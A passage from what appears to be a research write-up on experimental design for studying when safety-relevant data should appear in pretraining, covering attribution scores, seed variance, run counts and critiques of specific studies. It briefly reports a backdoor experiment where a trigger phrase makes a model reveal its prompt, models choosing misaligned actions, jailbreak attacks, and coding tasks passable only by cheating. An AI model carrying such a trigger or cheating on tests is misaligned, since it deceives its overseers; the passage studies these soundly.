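The approximation may also be least accurate during sensitive periods, which are the periods of most interest here. If the model changes quickly during a sensitive period, its gradients and Hessians will too. SOURCE assumes they are constant within a segment, and methods that rely on a few checkpoints could miss the period altogether. All the scores are also specific to the run that produced them, so they may no longer apply if the data is reordered. Moving 2 billion tokens of target data from late to early training changes the model at every step in between.

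Finally, the measure of the behavior must have a gradient. A refusal rate has none because it comes from sampling answers and judging each as a refusal or not. A researcher can instead use the log-probability of a typical refusal minus that of a typical harmful answer, averaged over many prompts. Ideally, the researcher would check on existing checkpoints that this difference rises and falls with the real refusal rate. If the behavior only appears after post-training, the calculation has to continue through that stage, which is especially difficult when that stage uses reinforcement learning.

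### Using attribution to choose runs

Because of these problems, attribution is better for choosing which models to train than as a substitute for training them. A researcher could start with one run in which the target data is spread evenly, split the run into perhaps ten periods, and compute a score for each target example. The researcher then averages the scores within each period, with and without dividing them by the learning rate. The undivided averages suggest when the data contributed most in this run. The divided averages suggest when the model might be more sensitive to the data, although recency still affects these averages.

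The scores can also predict the result of an equal-amount comparison. Let E(s, z) be the estimated effect of skipping example z at step s. If a target example z moves from step s to step r, and an ordinary example u moves from r to s to take its place, the predicted change in the behavior is

[E(s, z) − E(s, u)] − [E(r, z) − E(r, u)]

The total amount of each kind of data stays the same. Two of the four terms concern examples at steps where the model didn't train on them, so computing those terms takes extra gradient calculations. The prediction is most trustworthy when only a little data moves.

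The researcher can then write down the predicted difference and train two models, one with a block of target data in the highest-scoring period and the other with the same block in the lowest-scoring period. If the measured difference has the opposite sign from the prediction, the scores are a poor guide to timing for that behavior. If it has the same sign but is much larger, the examples are probably interacting, and a run with half the amount in each period would test this.

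The compute required limits how often this is worthwhile. For one behavior, an exact calculation with MAGIC takes about as much compute as training models with a block at five different positions. With only a few positions to compare, it is better to train the models. Attribution becomes more useful when there are many possible positions or many kinds of target data, or when a method that needs less compute, such as data value embedding, has already matched the results of retraining on a small model of the same design.

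## Random variation, cost and model size

Two copies of a model trained on the same plan with different random seeds will refuse somewhat different requests. A gap between an early and a late model may therefore be due to chance, and a researcher with only one run per condition can't tell how much of it is.

### Prompts, samples and training runs

Chance affects a measured refusal rate in three ways. The researcher tests a limited set of prompts, and a different set would give a different rate. The model usually samples its answers at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. The finished model also depends on the training seed, which determines its starting parameters and the order of its data.

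Suppose the true refusal rates of models trained on the same plan have a standard deviation of σ_run around an average of p. If each model answers n randomly chosen prompts once, the variance of a measured rate is about

σ_run² + p(1 − p)/n

With 500 prompts and a rate of 50%, the second term corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. If σ_run is 3 points (an assumed figure), the total standard deviation is 3.7 points. Ten times as many prompts would lower it to 3.1, but no number of prompts or samples could bring it below 3. Error bars over prompts or samples describe one trained model and don't include the variation between training runs.

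Evaluation and training can each add a lot of random variation. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) repeated an automated attack five times on each of several finished models, with 100 prompts each time, and the standard deviation of the safety rate reached 4.8 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the fine-tuning, with a fixed test of 1,000 questions and no random sampling of answers. The usual error bar for a test of that size is ±3.4 points, but variation between training runs was about twice as large.

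### How much pretraining runs differ

The fifty runs by van der Wal and colleagues cover five model sizes with ten seeds each. At a given size, most runs reached similar accuracy but often got different questions right. Agreement between seeds was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two runs with 410 million parameters went badly wrong, with sudden jumps in loss and lower final accuracy. If the true rate of bad runs at that size were two in ten, a comparison of two single runs would include at least one bad run 36% of the time. If the rate were two in fifty, as it was across all sizes, that would happen 8% of the time. Statistics of the parameters predicted which runs would end badly, but only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so stopping those runs early would save little compute.

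Studies of larger models have found different amounts of variation between seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and found large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), the scores of models trained on randomly selected text had standard deviations across training seeds of 0.4 to 0.6 points at 1.34 billion parameters and less than 0.1 at 3.33 billion. These figures are for averages over several benchmarks, which tend to vary less than a single measure of behavior, so a researcher who studies refusals has to measure the variation in refusals itself.

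Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the random variation between runs. *CRAX* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with 20 seeds per method, found two tasks where the confidence interval was narrower with three seeds than with all 20, because the first few runs happened to agree.

### Reordering the data is itself a source of noise

Two arms that start from the same parameters can still differ by chance if they see the data in different orders. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured this variation using sets of five models with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the starting parameters and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the parameters varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Fixing the starting parameters therefore reduced the standard deviation by only about 12%.

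In a timing experiment, moving the target data changes the order of the training data, so the results would shift somewhat even if timing had no effect. To control for this, researchers can train several runs on each schedule, keeping the target data in its assigned period but reshuffling the documents within each period for every run. They can then compare the difference between schedules with the spread among runs on the same schedule.

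With three runs per schedule, there are 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three. In two of these, every result in one group is higher than every result in the other, so this separation would happen by chance 10% of the time. With four runs per schedule, the chance falls to 3%. *ReScraper* (2026) used five runs for each of two web datasets, and the worst run on one dataset beat the best run on the other, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

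Changing the seed may not change the order of the training data, so this is worth checking. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports that its seed setting changed the starting parameters but not the shuffling, so all three runs in each group trained on the same batches in the same order. In a timing experiment, this mistake would hide much of the relevant variation.

Using the same seeds in both arms can make a comparison more precise. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a short stage of artificial data before ordinary pretraining helps. Three models trained without this stage scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the models trained with it on the same seeds scored 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points higher. On a grammar test, the difference ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. Matching seeds may help less when the two arms differ in the order of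 most of their data.

### How many runs are enough

Let σ be the standard deviation of the measured result between runs and Δ the difference the researcher wants to detect. For a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference, the number of runs per arm is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/Δ²

If σ is 3 points and Δ is 5 points, the formula gives 5.6, which rounds up to six runs per arm. This applies when the researcher already knows σ. Estimating σ from the same runs raises the number to seven.

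In a two-by-two design, an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect, so detecting an interaction takes about four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size. The table uses the simple formula, with totals rounded up so that each cell has the same number of runs.

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs for a 5-point main effect | Runs for a 5-point interaction |
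|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 8 | 24 |
| 3 points | 12 | 48 |
| 5 points | 32 | 128 |

Interactions are often smaller than main effects. An interaction half as large as the main effect takes 16 times as many runs to detect.

Few pretraining experiments come close to these numbers. If each arm has one run and σ is 3 points, two models trained on the *same* schedule would differ by more than 5 points about 24% of the time.

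Repeating only the post-training is cheaper but much less informative. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) separates variation between pretrained models from variation between post-training seeds, and calculates how many of each a study needs. With B pretrained models and S post-training runs for each, the variance of the average is

σ_base²/B + σ_post²/(B × S)

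Suppose σ_base is 3 points and σ_post is 2. Four post-training runs from one pretrained model give a standard error of 3.2 points, while one post-training run from each of four pretrained models gives 1.8.

### A dispute over error bars

The first results from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* appeared in a blog post whose main chart had no error bars. A reader asked whether the difference between early and late reflections was statistically significant. The researchers added confidence intervals and acknowledged that some overlapped, but still thought the signal was clear. They pointed to a second measure, the highest success rate that any set of attacks achieved against each model, which showed a stronger advantage for early reflections.

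The reader replied that this maximum also needed an error bar because it depended on a single set of attacks, which probably succeeded three times against the late model and never against the early one. If both models were equally vulnerable, all three successes would fall on the same model about a quarter of the time. Chance also tends to inflate the largest of several results.

Overlapping confidence intervals don't prove that two models are equal. A confidence interval for the difference is a better test, but even that can leave out variation between training runs. According to the appendix of *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the paper's intervals cover variation across prompts or test questions, but not training seeds, repeated sampling or errors by the AI judge. They support the claim that one particular early model did better than one particular late model, but can't show how often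 a new pair of models would give the same result. The single-seed models that Tice and colleagues trained have the same limitation.

### Sharing the early part of a run

Branching saves compute that can be used for repeated runs. For the 3-billion-parameter models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a full pretraining run took 6,300 GPU-hours and the late stage took about 1,900. A comparison made up of one early run, 90% of an ordinary run and one late stage therefore takes about 13,900 GPU-hours. The same comparison takes about 1,700 at 1.7 billion parameters, so seven repeats at the smaller size would use fewer GPU-hours than one comparison at the larger size.

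Late training stages that start from the same checkpoint all inherit whatever was unusual about it, so their results will probably agree more closely than those of completely separate runs. To measure the full variation, the researcher has to repeat the earlier training as well.

Researchers often measure random variation in small models and assume it is the same in larger ones, as in *ReScraper*, which repeated runs only for its smallest models. This assumption can be wrong in either direction. The standard deviation fell with model size in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, but of the fifty runs by van der Wal and colleagues, the only two that failed were at the largest size. Even one repeat at the larger size would roughly check the assumption.

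### Several experiments in one run

A single run can also hold several experiments if each one changes only a little of the data. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, placed ten experiments in one 210-billion-token run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The ten experiments together changed 1.8% of the tokens. One inserted answers to benchmark questions, another taught the model facts about invented entities, and a third made it reveal its prompt in response to a trigger phrase. The existing OLMo 2 model of the same size served as the control. The run reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies. Its accuracy on 10,000 unrelated questions was close to the control's (55.2% compared with 55.5%).

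The method assumes *no interference*, meaning that the result of each experiment has the same distribution whether or not the others are in the run. In symbols, if Yᵢ is the result of experiment i and T is any set of other experiments,

Yᵢ(i alone) and Yᵢ(i together with T) have the same distribution

Before the main run, Bordt and Pawelczyk tested whether the experiments interfered with each other, meaning that data from one changed the result of another. For each experiment, they trained briefly from an existing checkpoint, replacing about 1% of the ordinary data with data from that experiment, and then measured the results of all the experiments. Finally, they trained on data from all of them together. The test detected interference between similar benchmarks, as they expected. Training on answers to the easy version of a science test raised accuracy on the hard version by 6.2 points.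 They found no significant interference among the ten experiments.

A short test could still miss interference that builds up over a long run. Wei and colleagues checked more directly for interference among the texts they had inserted to study memorization. They trained three more models, each with only one of the three categories of inserted text, and each model memorized its texts about as well as the model trained on all three categories did.

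To test timing, a researcher could choose, say, ten unrelated narrow behaviors, insert the data for five early and five late, and swap the two groups in a second run. Anything that makes one run better at learning in general would then affect early and late behaviors alike. This wouldn't work well for broad safety behaviors, because training a model to refuse one kind of request will probably affect how it handles others. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn about experiments that target similar behaviors or change much of the data. Putting ten experiments in one run also doesn't repeat any of them.

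### Whether early data matters more in larger models

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* gives the most direct evidence on how model size changes the effect of timing. The table shows how many percentage points better the early model did than the late one.

| Test | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | about 4 | 19 |
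| Hardest constitution questions | about 7 | 14 |

The advantage on the full set of constitution questions and the late model's small advantage against jailbreaks both stayed about the same. The researchers conclude that small experiments may underestimate the benefits of early reflections, especially on tests that differ most from the training data.

The 15-point increase on the dilemmas is an interaction between timing and scale, calculated from four single runs. If σ were 3 points, the interaction's standard error would be 6 points, and the increase would be unlikely to arise by chance. If σ were 5 points, the standard error would be 10 points and the evidence would be weak. The 7-point increase on the hardest constitution questions could easily be due to chance in either case.

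Even if the increase is real, model size may not be the cause. The larger models trained on five times as many tokens and about five times as many reflections, so the amount of target data grew with model size. They also had a different network design and about 170 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 60 for the smaller models. The smaller models may have been too weak to handle the dilemmas, since all five chose the misaligned action between 62.7% and 67.0% of the time.

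Training an early and a late 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens would help separate these explanations. It would take 2,800 GPU-hours, about a fifth of the compute used for the existing larger pair. An early advantage near 19 points would suggest that model size is responsible, while one near 4 points would suggest that the longer training or the additional reflections are needed.

Wei and colleagues varied model size and training length separately. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 and 500 billion tokens, with and without the inserted texts. The larger models memorized texts after fewer repetitions, but longer training on other data weakened memorization. Because these effects oppose each other, an experiment that increased both size and length could have found little change.

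Harm from early data also seems to depend on the amount of training data. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, the larger language models were trained on more data but the larger image classifiers were not, which may be why the harm faded with size in the classifiers and not in the language models. Developers of large models usually increase model size and training data together, so the image classifier results are weak evidence that timing effects vanish at scale.

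Some effects don't appear in small models. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated their ten experiments at four model sizes and found that practice with math problems improved reasoning only in models with at least 546 million parameters. If timing has no effect in a pilot on a small model, the reason may be that the model can't yet do the task.

### OpenAI's test on a larger model

OpenAI's study *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested whether the findings of Tice and colleagues hold in a stronger model. OpenAI trained one copy of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, on about 340 million tokens of the documents in which AI systems behave well. A second copy got a similar number of tokens about AI systems that behave badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then received fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on math, coding and reasoning tasks,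 without any safety training.

On the multiple-choice questions from the original study, the copies trained on the good documents did best and those trained on the bad ones did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues had found, and OpenAI reports that the harm from the bad documents tended to disappear during reasoning training.

In more realistic conversations, the good documents had no consistent advantage over the bad ones. Both copies trained on documents did at least as well as the copy without them, and the copy trained on bad documents did best on a test of concern for human well-being. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make alignment more prominent to the model, which could help it learn good behavior in later training. In agentic tasks, such as coding problems that the model could pass only by cheating, the three copies didn't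 differ significantly on average.

These results are a good reason not to assume that benefits seen in smaller models will carry over to realistic tasks. They are weaker evidence about timing or model size, because OpenAI tested only one position and one amount, and its post-training also differed from that of Tice and colleagues. The documents may have been too late, too few or the wrong kind, or reinforcement learning may have overwritten their effect. OpenAI raises the possibility that 340 million tokens was too little and that the effect of earlier data might last longer. A direct test of timing would put the same 340 million tokens into pretraining, keep the later training identical, and repeat both the early and late versions with several random seeds.
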